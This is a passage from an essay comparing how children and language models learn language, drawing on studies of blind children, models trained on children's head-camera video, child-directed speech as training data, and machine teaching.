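Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman followed three blind children for their book *Language and Experience* (1985). The children started talking late, but by about the age of three they spoke much as sighted children do. One of them, Kelli, had worked out a sensible meaning for "look", which was to explore with her hands. When told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their faces upwards.

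In a larger study, *The Role of Vision in the Acquisition of Words*, Erin Campbell, Robyn Casillas and Elika Bergelson (2024) compared parents' reports of the words spoken by 40 blind children with those for more than 6,500 sighted children. The blind children were about half a year behind in early vocabulary on average, though they varied a lot. They knew much the same kinds of words as the sighted children.

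Suppose a blind two-year-old has the vocabulary of a sighted 18-month-old. She has needed 24 months of speech instead of 18, about a third more. This comparison is rough, because children also become better learners as they mature. But it suggests that sight only modestly reduces the amount of language a child needs, by far less than the factor of ten that would substantially narrow the data gap.

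Blind people also learn much about sight from other people's speech. In *There's More to "Sparkle" Than Meets the Eye* (2019), Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults to judge how similar pairs of verbs were in meaning. Those blind from birth distinguished verbs such as "peek" and "stare" much as sighted people did. A language model can also learn these distinctions from words alone, but blind people learn them from far fewer words.

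The evidence from deafblind people is more limited. Helen Keller, the best-known case, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after she had begun to say a few words. Anne Sullivan started spelling words into her hand when Keller was six, and Keller went on to earn a university degree and write a dozen books. Her life shows how much a person can learn through touch, but not what someone could learn without any early sight or hearing. People who are deafblind from birth vary widely in how much language they acquire. Many have other disabilities, and many do not get early access to a language they can feel. Patel's claim that blind people and deaf people have normal intelligence is therefore much better supported than the same claim about everyone born deafblind.

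Defenders of sensory experience can reply that blind children still have touch, action and conversation. A blind child can feel a cup, drop it, hear it break and ask what happened, while a model trained only on text can do none of this. This reply supports the view that experience in general helps, but it doesn't support LeCun's calculation, which counts only sight. Because blind children miss most of the sensory bytes, experience would have to help them through what it contains or how they obtain it.

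### Training models on what children see

Researchers have also tested the argument by training models on recordings from a child's point of view. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They paired 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. This is the model that MIT Technology Review described.

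One network turned each frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training used a method called contrastive learning, which made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance had occurred together and less similar when they had not. A model that repeatedly receives "ball" with pictures of balls should learn to link the word to the object, even though many of the pictures also contain a rug, a chair and someone's feet.

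The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and having it pick the matching picture from four. On 22 kinds of thing from the child's own videos, it scored 61.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. When the researchers trained it on randomly shuffled pairs of frames and utterances, the score fell to 26.7%, so the model had learned from the connection between what the child saw and what people were saying at the time. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored only 66.7%.

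The model did much worse with unfamiliar pictures. It scored 34.7% on photographs of 64 kinds of object against a white background, while CLIP scored 99.4%. A two-year-old who knows the word "spoon" can usually recognise a new spoon. However, the recordings covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

More recordings of the same child improved the results only modestly. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* (Vong and Lake, 2026) used automatic transcripts to extend the experiment to about 500 hours of recordings from three children. For the original child, 3.5 times as much data raised the score on the 22 categories from 56.9% to 63.2%. On a new test with 41 categories, the best models for the three children scored 51%, 49% and 43%.

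Vong and Lake suggest that these differences depend on how many utterances clearly match what is in view. The original child's recordings had 9,320 such pairs, against 3,514 and 3,223 for the others. The models' scores follow the same order, but the second child's model scored only two points below the first's, with little more than a third as many pairs. With just three children, other differences between their homes could easily explain the results.

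### Why most of the video teaches few words

A larger collection, BabyView, contains recordings from dozens of families. *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) introduced a public challenge in which entrants may train only on 863 hours of these videos. The main test has about 3,700 questions on words and grammar, each with two options, so guessing scores 50%.

Lin and colleagues trained a contrastive model and a generative one, which learned to write the words that accompany a picture. They also trained both on similar amounts of other material. The table includes their measure of how well words match pictures in each collection, which runs from 0, where real pairs match no better than shuffled ones, to 1.

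| Training material | Match | Contrastive model | Generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned very little from the children's videos. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the weak match between what is said and what is seen, and they tested this by shuffling the photographs' captions. The more captions they shuffled, the worse the models did, and both models scored about 50% when every caption was shuffled.

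But a weak match between words and images cannot easily explain the whole result. With three quarters of the captions shuffled, the contrastive model still scored 61.2%, well above its score on BabyView. Captioned photographs have other advantages, including clear views and longer descriptions. A child's camera swings around, and the object someone is talking about may be half hidden or at the edge of the frame.

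In a later study, *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026) separated learning to see from learning to match words to objects. They used 2,441 hours of BabyView from 48 children. They started with networks that had already learned to process images and trained only the links to words. Some of these networks had learned from about 1.7 billion internet images, and others from the 9.7 million frames in BabyView.

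The model scored 81.6% with the best internet-trained network on a test of 60 common objects, choosing from four pictures each time. It scored far lower with networks trained on the children's videos, though still clearly above chance. Both kinds of network could sort the test photographs almost perfectly, so the difficulty came from learning to recognise the objects in cluttered homes, not from telling them apart in the test.

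The data gap therefore appears in vision as well. At one view per second, a four-year-old has had about 58 million views, many of them nearly identical. The better network learned from about thirty times as many images. It may also have benefited because people usually take photographs with the subject centered and in focus.

Most of what people said in the videos did not help the model learn names for things. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, a large Google model, to select the utterances that referred to something visible. Gemini selected only about 10%, though human checks suggested that the true share was nearer 16%. Training on the selected utterances alone gave a score of 88.8%, higher than training on everything. Removing them reduced accuracy sharply, while removing an equally large set of other utterances slightly improved it.

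For this task, training on a well-chosen tenth of the data worked better than training on all of it. However, Gemini had already learned from enormous amounts of text and images before it selected that tenth. A toddler has to find the useful moments herself, perhaps by following her father's gaze or noticing what he points at.

Seeing things could still shrink the data gap if it also made the rest of language easier to learn, but experiments have so far found little sign of this. Lin and colleagues tested their language networks on text alone before and after training them with pictures, and the scores stayed about the same or fell. The multimodal track in BabyLM also produced no clear benefit.

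### Learning about objects from video

Children may learn more than words from looking. They also learn how far away things are, which parts move together and what happens when a hand pushes a cup. Models trained on children's videos have done much better at this than at learning words. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of BabyView, or about three months of waking experience, without words or labels.

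The network received one full frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and had to fill in the rest of the later frame. To do this well, it had to work out the objects' appearance from the earlier frame and their motion from the visible pieces of the later one.

Once the network was trained, the researchers could use its predictions to find objects in a picture. They shifted one small patch, such as part of a mug's handle, and had the network predict the next frame. If the rest of the mug moved with the patch while the table stayed still, they could treat everything that moved as one object. They measured distance in a similar way, from how far things appeared to shift between two cameras' views.

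The network identified the farther of two points with over 90% accuracy, and it separated objects about as well as several systems trained on human labels. It scored close to 100% in almost every category of a test on what happens when a hand moves one or two objects. A version trained on only 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks.

The physical test was fairly lenient. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than the starting frame was, and the researchers showed the network where the hand would end up. They didn't test the network for object permanence, the understanding that a hidden object still exists.

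Even so, a comparison in the same study is important for premise 3. In its standard form, V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that uses LeCun's approach, also scored close to 100% on most of the physical test. When Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView instead, it fell well short of their network. Both models trained on the same recordings, so the difference came from how they learned. Poor results with children's videos are therefore partly due to the learning methods, and better methods can learn much more from the same experience.

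### Choosing what to learn from

A recording shows what a child saw but not why she looked. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to get next. Suppose a child wants to know how far she can push a cup over the edge of a table before it falls, and the answer could be any of 1,000 positions. If she always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs about 10 tries. If someone else chooses the positions at random, she needs about 1,500 on average to find the exact point. She reasons equally well in both cases, but choosing her own tests reduces the data she needs by 99%.

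A child cannot learn grammar by repeatedly halving a list of possible languages, since few things divide so neatly. But she can bring an unfamiliar object to her mother and ask what it is. Her mother's answer will probably be about something the child is looking at and does not yet know, which is rare in the ordinary talk that Frank and colleagues analysed.

Rowland and colleagues put this kind of activity at the centre of their framework for language acquisition. In their framework, a child's growing physical, social and mental abilities change what she can learn from. A baby who starts to crawl, for example, can reach more objects and hear more from her parents about them. On this account, the useful data depend on the child's stage of development, so no fixed collection of recordings can fully reproduce them.

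Some evidence comes from *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024), which used head-camera and eye-tracking recordings of 38 pairs of toddlers and caregivers. The researchers cropped the video around where the toddlers looked, and made other versions using adults' gaze, random points or no eye movements. Networks trained on the toddlers' version learned to recognise objects more reliably than those trained on the adults', mainly because toddlers look for longer at things they are holding.

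Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the effect of action more directly in 1963. They put pairs of kittens in a striped drum. One kitten could walk around, while the other rode in a basket that a system of bars moved in the same way, so both saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop. The kittens in the baskets learned to do so only after they had spent some time moving freely. Seeing the same things was not enough for them to learn these responses, though the experiment provides little evidence about language.

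Active learning complicates premise 3. When a parent chooses useful examples, the child benefits from better data, but when the child chooses them because she notices what she doesn't know, her choices are part of what makes her a good learner. A model trained on recordings of her experience gets the same examples, but she chose them to fill gaps in her own knowledge, and the model may have different gaps.

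### Separating more data from better-chosen data

Researchers could compare the two explanations by adapting Held and Hein's design. They could place several copies of the same model in a simulated home with a simulated parent:

1. One copy moves around, handles objects and asks for their names.
2. A second copy receives a recording of everything the first one saw and heard, but cannot act.
3. A third receives the same amount of randomly chosen experience.
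4. Further copies receive ten or a hundred times as much random experience.

If children learn well mainly because they receive a lot of sensory data, the last group should do best, and the first three copies should perform about equally. If the selection matters, the copy with the recording should do better than the one with an equal amount of random experience. Any further advantage for the copy that acts would come from choosing examples that fill gaps in its own knowledge or from observing the effects of its own actions. The amount of random experience needed to match the copy that acts would measure the value of those choices.

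Existing evidence suggests that selection matters more than quantity for learning the names of things. Frank and colleagues got a better result from a tenth of the utterances, and blind children catch up without most of the bytes in LeCun's calculation. Quantity may matter more for recognising objects, since the network trained on 1.7 billion internet images did much better. But those images were also clearer and more varied than the children's videos, so the comparison doesn't separate quantity from quality. A fairer test would be to train a network on 9.7 million internet images, the number of frames in BabyView, and measure how much of the advantage remained.

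## Child-directed speech as training data

Children choose some of what they learn from, but adults choose much of it for them. Many adults also speak differently to small children, in a style researchers call child-directed speech. If this speech teaches more per word than ordinary language does, that may be why children need fewer words. The advantage that Premise 3 attributes to the learner would then come from the parents.

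### How adults talk to small children

Suppose a mother dressing her two-year-old says, "Where's your shoe? Is it under the chair? There it is! There's your shoe. Let's put your shoe on." That evening she tells her husband, "I was late because I spent ten minutes hunting for her shoe, which she'd hidden behind the radiator." She uses about the same number of words each time, but the child hears five short sentences, two of them questions, with the word "shoe" three times and the shoe in front of her. The husband hears one long sentence about something that happened that morning.

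Transcripts contain the same differences on a larger scale. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) compared four English collections of equal size. The last column of the table gives the number of different three-word sequences divided by the total number of such sequences, so a lower figure means more repetition.

| Collection | Words per sentence | Different three-word sequences |
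|---|---|---|
| Speech to children | 4.6 | 42% |
| Conversations between adults | 9.3 | 44% |
| British books, periodicals and other written texts | 20.4 | 68% |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 72% |

By this measure, adults repeat themselves almost as much with each other as with children. The bigger difference is between speech and writing.

An earlier paper by the same group, *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025), counted only what adults said to children. The adults' sentences averaged 6.1 words in English, 6.5 in French and 5.6 in German, and about 40% of the English ones were questions. According to *The function and evolution of child-directed communication*, child-directed speech also has a small vocabulary, diminutives such as "doggy", and variation sets, which are runs of sentences that partly repeat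 each other, like the mother's remarks about the shoe.

Adults also change their pitch when they speak to children. *Vowel acoustics of Nungon child-directed speech, adult dyadic conversation, and foreigner-directed monologues* found that men and women speaking Nungon, a language of Papua New Guinea, used a higher and more varied pitch with children aged two and three than with adults. They did not exaggerate their vowels for the children, although speakers did for a foreigner, so not every feature that researchers associate with child-directed speech is universal.

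Talk about what is present may be less common than the shoe example implies. Most utterances in Frank and colleagues' home videos did not refer to anything visible, though the utterances included speech to people other than the child.

### Evidence that it helps children

For *Talking to Children Matters* (2013), Adriana Weisleder and Anne Fernald made day-long recordings of 29 infants aged 19 months in low-income, Spanish-speaking families in the United States. The infants adults spoke to more often had larger vocabularies at 24 months and recognised familiar words faster. The amount of speech the infants overheard was unrelated to their vocabularies.

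The study covered only 29 children and was not an experiment, so other explanations are possible. Talkative parents may pass on genes for verbal ability, and a chatty child may prompt her parents to talk more. *The Emergence of Modern Languages*, a review of this and related work, says heredity may explain part of the link but cites evidence that parents' speech also has an effect of its own. Coaching studies test this more directly because they change how parents talk. Feng, Goodman and Frank cite one in which coaching increased back-and-forth conversation and advanced the infants' language.

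*The function and evolution of child-directed communication* reports that children who hear more repetition tend to understand more words, and that variation sets have been linked to better learning in both home recordings and experiments.

Kempe, Ota and Schaeffler were more sceptical in a 2024 review. Padovani and colleagues summarise it as finding that evidence for the benefits of child-directed speech is scarce and mostly concerns narrow matters, such as the melody of speech and distinguishing child-directed from adult-directed speech. The evidence that it helps children learn grammar, the area where the data gap is easiest to measure, is thin.

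### Children who hear little of it

If children needed adults to simplify language for them, those who rarely hear simplified speech should struggle to learn to talk. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* cites a study in which toddlers in a Yucatec Maya village in Mexico heard 55 utterances an hour directed at them, compared with 605 for toddlers in Chicago. Up to 80% of the utterances around the Maya children were meant for someone else.

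Anthropologists report that children in such communities pass basic milestones at similar ages to children elsewhere, but most of these reports are descriptive, and the few studies with measurements are inconclusive. In the Yucatec study, directed speech predicted how fast vocabulary grew and overheard speech did not, which agrees with Weisleder and Fernald's findings.

The Tseltal Maya infants tested in the paper hear at most a third as much directed speech as North American children, and much of it consists of brief instructions such as "don't cry". To test word knowledge, the researchers showed each infant two pictures while the mother named one of them. The share of time infants spent looking at a picture was higher when it was named than when the other picture was named, for all eight pairs of nouns and for 17 of the 21 infants.

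| Age | Tseltal infants | American infants in an earlier study |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest group, up to 9 months | 4 points | 7 points |
| 10 to 13 months | 13 points | 6 points |
| 14 to 16 months | 25 points | 29 points |

The researchers did not design the study to compare the two countries, and each age group is small. Recognising a few common nouns is also an easy task, and it doesn't show how many words the infants knew. But the scores give no sign of the severe delay one would expect if infants learned words almost entirely from speech directed at them.

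A second experiment used respectful greeting terms that Tseltal adults exchange with each other and never say to infants. The infants recognised some of these too, so they must have learned them by overhearing. Adults call out these greetings loudly and with a distinctive melody, so the greetings stand out much as child-directed speech does and are easier to learn than most overheard words.

Hearing little directed speech may still weaken some language skills. Among the Tsimane', who also speak little to infants, *Infant-directed input and literacy effects on phonological processing* tested how well people could repeat invented words. Children and adults scored lower than people in earlier studies, even after matching for age, literacy and word length. This could be a lasting effect of hearing little directed speech in infancy, but the researchers warn that the studies differed in many other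 ways. The test also measures skill with unfamiliar sounds, not the age at which someone learned to talk.

*Children Learn Best From Their Peers* found that almost half of the speech directed to Shipibo-Konibo children came from other children. Children are less likely than adults to choose their words to help a learner.

Together, these studies suggest that adults' simplified speech speeds up language learning but is not necessary for it. The effect on speed looks modest. One study found that American two-year-olds from poorer families were six months behind their better-off peers, and attributed the lag to a difference in child-directed speech. Even if that explanation is right, the slower group needed only about a third more time to reach the same point, which is a tiny difference compared with the data gap between children and language models.

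### An advantage for child speech

Researchers can train one copy of a language model on simplified speech and another on the same number of words from encyclopedia articles, so that only the text differs. Assigning children to hear one or the other would be unethical.

Huebner, Sulem and colleagues (2021), in *BabyBERTa*, trained a small BERT-type model on 5 million words of American adults' speech to children aged one to six. They also trained the same model separately on similar amounts of Wikipedia and of news articles that professionals had simplified for schoolchildren. On minimal pairs whose words were about equally common in all three collections, the model scored 77.2% after training on speech to children, 73.0% after Wikipedia and 79.0% after simplified news.

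Much of the advantage over Wikipedia came from sentences involving questions, which make up no more than 1% of the Wikipedia text. At the rate of improvement in *Baby Scale*, a four-point advantage equals the gain from training on about three times as much text. This is a rough conversion between different models.

The paper is better known for comparing its small model with RoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained on 30 billion words. The best version of the small model scored 80.5%, and RoBERTa scored 81.0%. The small model came this close with 6,000 times less data, but mostly for reasons other than the child speech. When the researchers trained RoBERTa's design on the same 5 million words, it scored only 59.2%. The most important change was to the training task. BERT-type models normally have to predict both hidden words and some visible ones, which they can simply copy. Removing the visible-word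 predictions raised the small model's score from 56.4% to 80.5%.

The near-tie also depends on the scoring method. When the researchers hid each word in turn and added up the prediction penalties, RoBERTa's score rose to 90.2%, while the small model averaged 78.0%.

### Later tests of grammar and word meaning

In *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024) used a larger collection, about 29 million words of English conversations with children, including the children's replies. They compared it with four other collections of the same size. The table gives the results for GPT-2, with word meaning again measured by how closely word similarity in the model matches people's judgements.

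| Training text | Grammar | Word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 78.3% | 0.24 |
| Conversations with children, invented by GPT-4 | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| Wikipedia | 78.2% | 0.32 |
| Film and television subtitles | 81.0% | 0.38 |
| BabyLM's mixture | 82.9% | 0.42 |

Real conversations with children were no better than Wikipedia for grammar and were the worst of the five for word meaning. The mixture did best overall, so variety seems to help a model more than simplicity does. This fits a result from Huebner and colleagues, whose model scored 83.8% when trained on a combination of speech to children, simplified news and Wikipedia, against 78.9% for the same amount of Wikipedia alone.

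Results on grammar may conflict partly because test sentences can favour one collection's vocabulary. In 2025, Padovani and colleagues trained models on either child speech or Wikipedia text in English, French and German, using 2.3 to 4.3 million words of each kind of text. In the English data, "daddy" occurs 7,028 times in the child speech and five times in the Wikipedia text, while "surgeon" occurs three times in the child speech and 60 times in the Wikipedia text. On existing tests, GPT-2 models trained on child speech did better on one English test (76% against 69%), but Wikipedia models did better on subject-verb agreement in all three languages.

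The researchers then wrote new agreement tests using only words that appeared in the training data of both kinds of model. One set covered the common and rare words of child speech, and the other did the same for Wikipedia. The Wikipedia models scored higher on both sets in every language, at 72% to 88%, compared with 63% to 78% for the child-speech models.

This is good evidence that child-directed speech has no general advantage for learning grammar, but subject-verb agreement is only one part of grammar, and may be one that is hard to learn from speech to children. Adults sometimes leave out the agreement marking, as in "Doggy want a biscuit?", and in short sentences other words rarely come between a subject and its verb.

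Child-directed speech might be more likely to help with learning the meanings of verbs. In an earlier study of 32 verbs, You and colleagues argued that speech to children is especially good for learning what verbs mean without much grammar. Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of verbs with sentence pairs such as "You can sit out here by me on the other stool" and the same sentence with "try" in place of "sit".

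The model trained on speech to children chose the right verb 92.9% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the words within each training sentence, its accuracy fell by 13 points. Models trained on written text lost one to three points more, so training on speech to children made the model slightly less dependent on word order. But a model trained on conversations between adults lost about as much, so the benefit seems to come from conversation in general.

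### The order of the conversations

Parents use longer sentences as their children grow, so the order in which children hear language might help them learn. Feng, Goodman and Frank divided the conversations into five groups by the child's age and trained a model on one group at a time. The model scored 75.6% on grammar with the youngest group first, 77.6% with the oldest first and 76.9% in random order. Its scores for word meaning hardly changed.

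Huebner and colleagues had found that training order had a large effect. Their model scored 80.3% when it trained on child-directed speech before simplified news, and 74.3% in the reverse order. When they replaced the child-directed speech with Wikipedia, the order made no clear difference. The later study's result may be compatible with theirs, because about 90% of its conversations involved children aged two to five, and speech to a two-year-old is much more like speech to a five-year-old than like a news article.

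The order of utterances within a conversation matters a little more. In the mother's remarks, "There it is!" makes sense only after the question about the shoe. Shuffling the utterances within each conversation lowered the grammar score by only one point, about as much as the score varied between training runs. The effect on word meaning was clearer. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues reported that the word-meaning score fell from 0.21 to 0.16.

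### Comparing homes

Some parents' speech may be better training data than others'. Feng and Frank looked for such differences by training a separate model on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes, then testing every model on new speech from all 16. They repeated the process with different samples and starting parameters, training 144 models in total.

Every child's models predicted speech from that child's own home better than speech from other homes. The average advantage was 0.77 bits per word, so the models gave words spoken at home about 1.7 times as much probability as words spoken in other homes. The advantage was just as large when the researchers tested only speech by people other than the child, and some of it remained 6 to 12 months later.

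But the models had mainly adapted to each family's vocabulary. About 95% of the advantage came from words that did not occur in a model's training text, although these were only 6% of the words in the test. A model's prediction error is large each time one of these words comes up, such as another family's pet names or favourite toys. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words produced much the same pattern of similarity between homes.

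Grammar scores varied much less between homes than between training runs. Mixing speech from up to 18 homes, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, helped models predict the children's speech as a group but did not clearly improve their grammar. With 250,000 words, the models showed a hint of improvement on one test but not on another.

These results give no sign that some parents' speech teaches grammar much better than others'. However, 100,000 words is only about eight days of speech at the Denver average. Models trained on so little text learn hardly any grammar, so differences between homes would be hard to detect.

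### What a transcript leaves out

Feng, Goodman and Frank conclude that their results support the idea that children's advantage comes from more efficient learning rather than better data. That would favour premise 3. But they tested transcripts, which omit much of what a parent does. A mother may wait until her daughter looks at a shoe, hold it up, stress the word and pause for an answer, but the transcript will include only the words "There's your shoe."

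Parents also respond to what a child already knows. If a girl says "Shoe off", her mother might reply, "Yes, your shoe came off", which corrects her grammar while she is thinking about the shoe. A model can train on this exchange, but the mother is correcting the girl's mistake, not one the model made. The child's own speech contains useful information. In Feng and Frank's study, removing it from the training text harmed prediction more than removing the same amount of speech at random, though it did not affect grammar scores.

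Models may also be unable to benefit from the features that survive transcription. Short sentences help a listener who can hold only a few words in mind, but GPT-2 was trained on passages of 1,024 tokens. A model processes every token, so it does not need the lively voice that keeps a toddler listening. Nor does it need the clear pauses that help an infant find where words begin, because a transcript already separates words with spaces.

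Repetition may even harm a model. Padovani and colleagues suggest that a model trained on repetitive text can rely more on memorising particular words, while varied text forces it to learn general rules. Their evidence is weak, since the correlation they measured could easily be due to chance. If they are right, repetition might help a toddler but hinder a model learning from the same 5 million words.

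Models trained on sound avoid some of these problems. Padovani and colleagues cite an experiment by Gelderloos, Chrupała and Alishahi in which models learned to connect recorded speech with its meaning. Speech to children helped early in training, but models trained on speech to adults eventually did better on new examples. This pattern would fit the evidence from children, who seem to learn faster with simplified speech but still learn to talk when they hear little of it.

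A fair test would also need gaze, timing and a parent who responds to the learner. If these greatly reduced the amount of language a learner needed, part of the data gap would come from the child's situation, although the child would still have to be a learner who follows a gaze and notices a correction. The evidence from the Tseltal infants limits how much such a result could explain. They can hear their mothers clearly from the sling and sometimes see what their mothers are looking at, but they get little of the patient, responsive talk that a transcript leaves out.

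## How teaching and transmission make culture easier to learn

Older people can also reduce the data a child needs in ways other than simplifying their speech. Someone who already has a skill can pick the examples that teach it fastest. Languages may also become easier to learn as they pass from person to person, because learners tend to drop or change whatever they find hard. In both cases, a child learns quickly partly because of what other people have already done.

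### What well-chosen examples are worth

Suppose a girl is learning to tell whether a plum is ripe from its softness, measured from 0 to 100. Every plum above a certain cut-off is ripe, and she wants to find the cut-off to within one point.

If she picks up plums at random and her grandmother tells her which are ripe, she can use the firmest ripe plum as her estimate. She will be more than one point out only if none of her plums falls in the one-point stretch just above the true cut-off. If all degrees of softness are equally common, each plum misses that stretch with probability 0.99. To be 95% confident, she needs enough plums that the chance of them all missing it is 5%:

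0.99^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 300

If she chooses which plums to ask about, she can halve the range of possible cut-offs each time. Seven plums are then enough, because seven halvings narrow the range by a factor of 128. Her grandmother, who knows the cut-off, can teach it with only two plums no more than a point apart, one just short of ripe and one just ripe.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar example to show that the teacher's advantage grows with the precision required. To find the cut-off to within a tenth of a point, the girl would need about 3,000 random plums or 10 she chose herself, but her grandmother would still need to show her only two.

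Real teachers may not choose the best pair of examples. *Machine Teaching*, a web page of research summaries, describes an experiment by Faisal Khan, Xiaojin Zhu and Bilge Mutlu which found that people teaching a cut-off start with the clearest cases, such as a rock-hard plum and a very soft one.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, defined a general measure of how many examples a teacher needs, the teaching dimension. For each rule in a set of possible rules, find the smallest group of examples that fits that rule and no other. The teaching dimension is the size of the largest of these groups:

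teaching dimension = max over rules (fewest examples that single out the rule)

The teaching dimension can be large even when the rules are simple. Suppose a cupboard holds 50 bottles, and a child knows only that either all of them are safe or exactly one is dangerous. Her father can teach her that the drain cleaner is dangerous with one example. To teach her that everything is safe, he has to show her all 50, since any bottle he leaves out could be the dangerous one. The teaching dimension is therefore 50. Goldman and Kearns prove that in cases like this, removing one rule (here, "everything is safe") reduces the teaching dimension to one.

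### Knowing that someone chose the examples

Goldman and Kearns wanted their measure to apply to any learner who considers only rules that fit the examples, even one who doesn't know that a teacher chose them. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code. But a learner who knows she is being taught can often learn from fewer examples. If the child trusts her father to point out any dangerous bottle, and he shows her only a safe one, she can conclude that the others are safe too.

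Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked formulas, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(teacher chooses examples | idea) ∝ P(learner believes idea | examples)

P(learner believes idea | examples) ∝ P(teacher chooses examples | idea) × P(idea)

One formula describes a helpful teacher, who favours examples that will lead the learner to the right idea. The other describes a learner who applies Bayes' rule, taking into account which examples such a teacher would choose. Each formula depends on the other, so researchers calculate them in turn until the answers stop changing.

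They tested the theory on 73 students with a game about a hidden rectangle. Students acting as teachers marked points inside or outside the rectangle to help someone else guess where it was. After adjusting for area, they were almost seven times as likely to put an inside point in a corner as elsewhere. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not.

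Two points can therefore convey a rectangle to someone who knows that a teacher chose them. A learner who doesn't know this may need six points, two at opposite corners and one just outside each side to rule out larger rectangles. The groups did not see the same points, so the comparison is imperfect, but the results match the theory.

Most machine learning programs cannot make this inference. Zhu and colleagues point out that these programs usually treat their examples as random draws, even when someone has chosen them carefully. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) demonstrated an early exception that learns text patterns partly by accounting for how people choose helpful examples. Knowing how to use good teaching is an advantage in the learner, which supports premise 3.

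### Infants' readiness for teaching

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think infants are prepared to learn in this way. In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), they propose that human communication is adapted for passing on general knowledge, especially knowledge whose purpose a learner can't work out by watching. On their account, infants notice signals that someone is addressing them, expect those signals to refer to something, and tend to assume that what they learn about one thing applies to others of its kind. *Meaning as mentalization* suggests that infants may recognise three such signals by four or five months: eye contact, turn-taking and infant-directed speech.

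Suppose a father catches his daughter's eye, holds up a fork and shows her how to spear pasta. If she assumes the lesson applies to all forks, she doesn't need to see it repeated with each one.

This assumption can also mislead a child. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Topál and colleagues in which an adult repeatedly hid a toy under one container while calling a 10-month-old's name and looking back and forth between the child and the container. The adult then hid the toy under a second container while the child watched. Infants often kept searching under the first container, but made this mistake less often when the adult had not used these signals. One explanation is that the signals led infants to take the game as a lesson about where the toy belongs.

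### The cost of being taught

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested whether teaching also makes children explore less. They gave 85 preschoolers at a science museum a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reflection. For one group, the experimenter said she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. For a second group, she did the same but stopped immediately afterwards, saying she had to go and write something down. For a third, she made it squeak as if by accident, and for a fourth, she only showed them the toy. Every child could then play with it for as long as they liked.

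| What the child saw | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full lesson | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Apparent accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The taught children were probably drawing a sensible conclusion. Suppose a child starts with even odds on whether the toy does anything besides squeak, and a helpful teacher would leave out another function only one time in ten. After a full lesson that shows only the squeak, the child should put the odds at ten to one that the toy does nothing else. If the squeak happens by accident, her odds should stay even. The interrupted lesson is the best evidence for this explanation, because those children received the same demonstration and attention but had reason to think there was more to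 come.

In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing a lesson given to another child, but not after one given to an adult, who might need to learn something different. The study suggests that teaching can reduce the data learners need for the lesson itself while making them less likely to find what the teacher left out. It covers only a few minutes with one toy, so it doesn't establish that taught children become less curious.

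### How common teaching is

Anthropologists disagree about whether people in all societies teach their children. In *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, Hewlett and Roulette (2016) quote David Lancy's conclusion that teaching has been largely "superfluous" in passing on culture throughout history. Lancy means instruction by dedicated adults, adapted to the student's stage of development, as in Western schools. Hewlett and Roulette define teaching more broadly, as any change in behaviour meant to help another person learn.

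Researchers filmed ten infants among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of central Africa, for an hour each and found several kinds of teaching, including the kind that Csibra and Gergely describe. The researchers defined teaching broadly, to include giving a baby a knife to try out and turning a baby on one's lap to face other people. The sample is small, and a civil war prevented them from returning to film more families. *Oral Storytelling as Evidence of Pedagogy in Forager Societies* argues that storytelling is also a form of teaching.

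Much of the dispute is about what counts as teaching. Small acts of help are probably universal, but planned lessons are not. The Tseltal infants learned words they had only overheard, and children in societies without planned lessons still learn to talk and to do difficult work, so such lessons cannot be essential to human data efficiency.

Researchers also disagree about where teaching comes from. Csibra and Gergely (2011), in *Natural pedagogy as evolutionary adaptation*, argue that natural selection shaped the human ability to pass on culture by communication. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, argue that children learn how to teach by being taught, and that teaching methods have improved over generations. If Brandl and colleagues are right, some of children's data efficiency comes from inherited culture, because they are taught with methods that earlier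 generations worked out.

### Languages that become easier to learn

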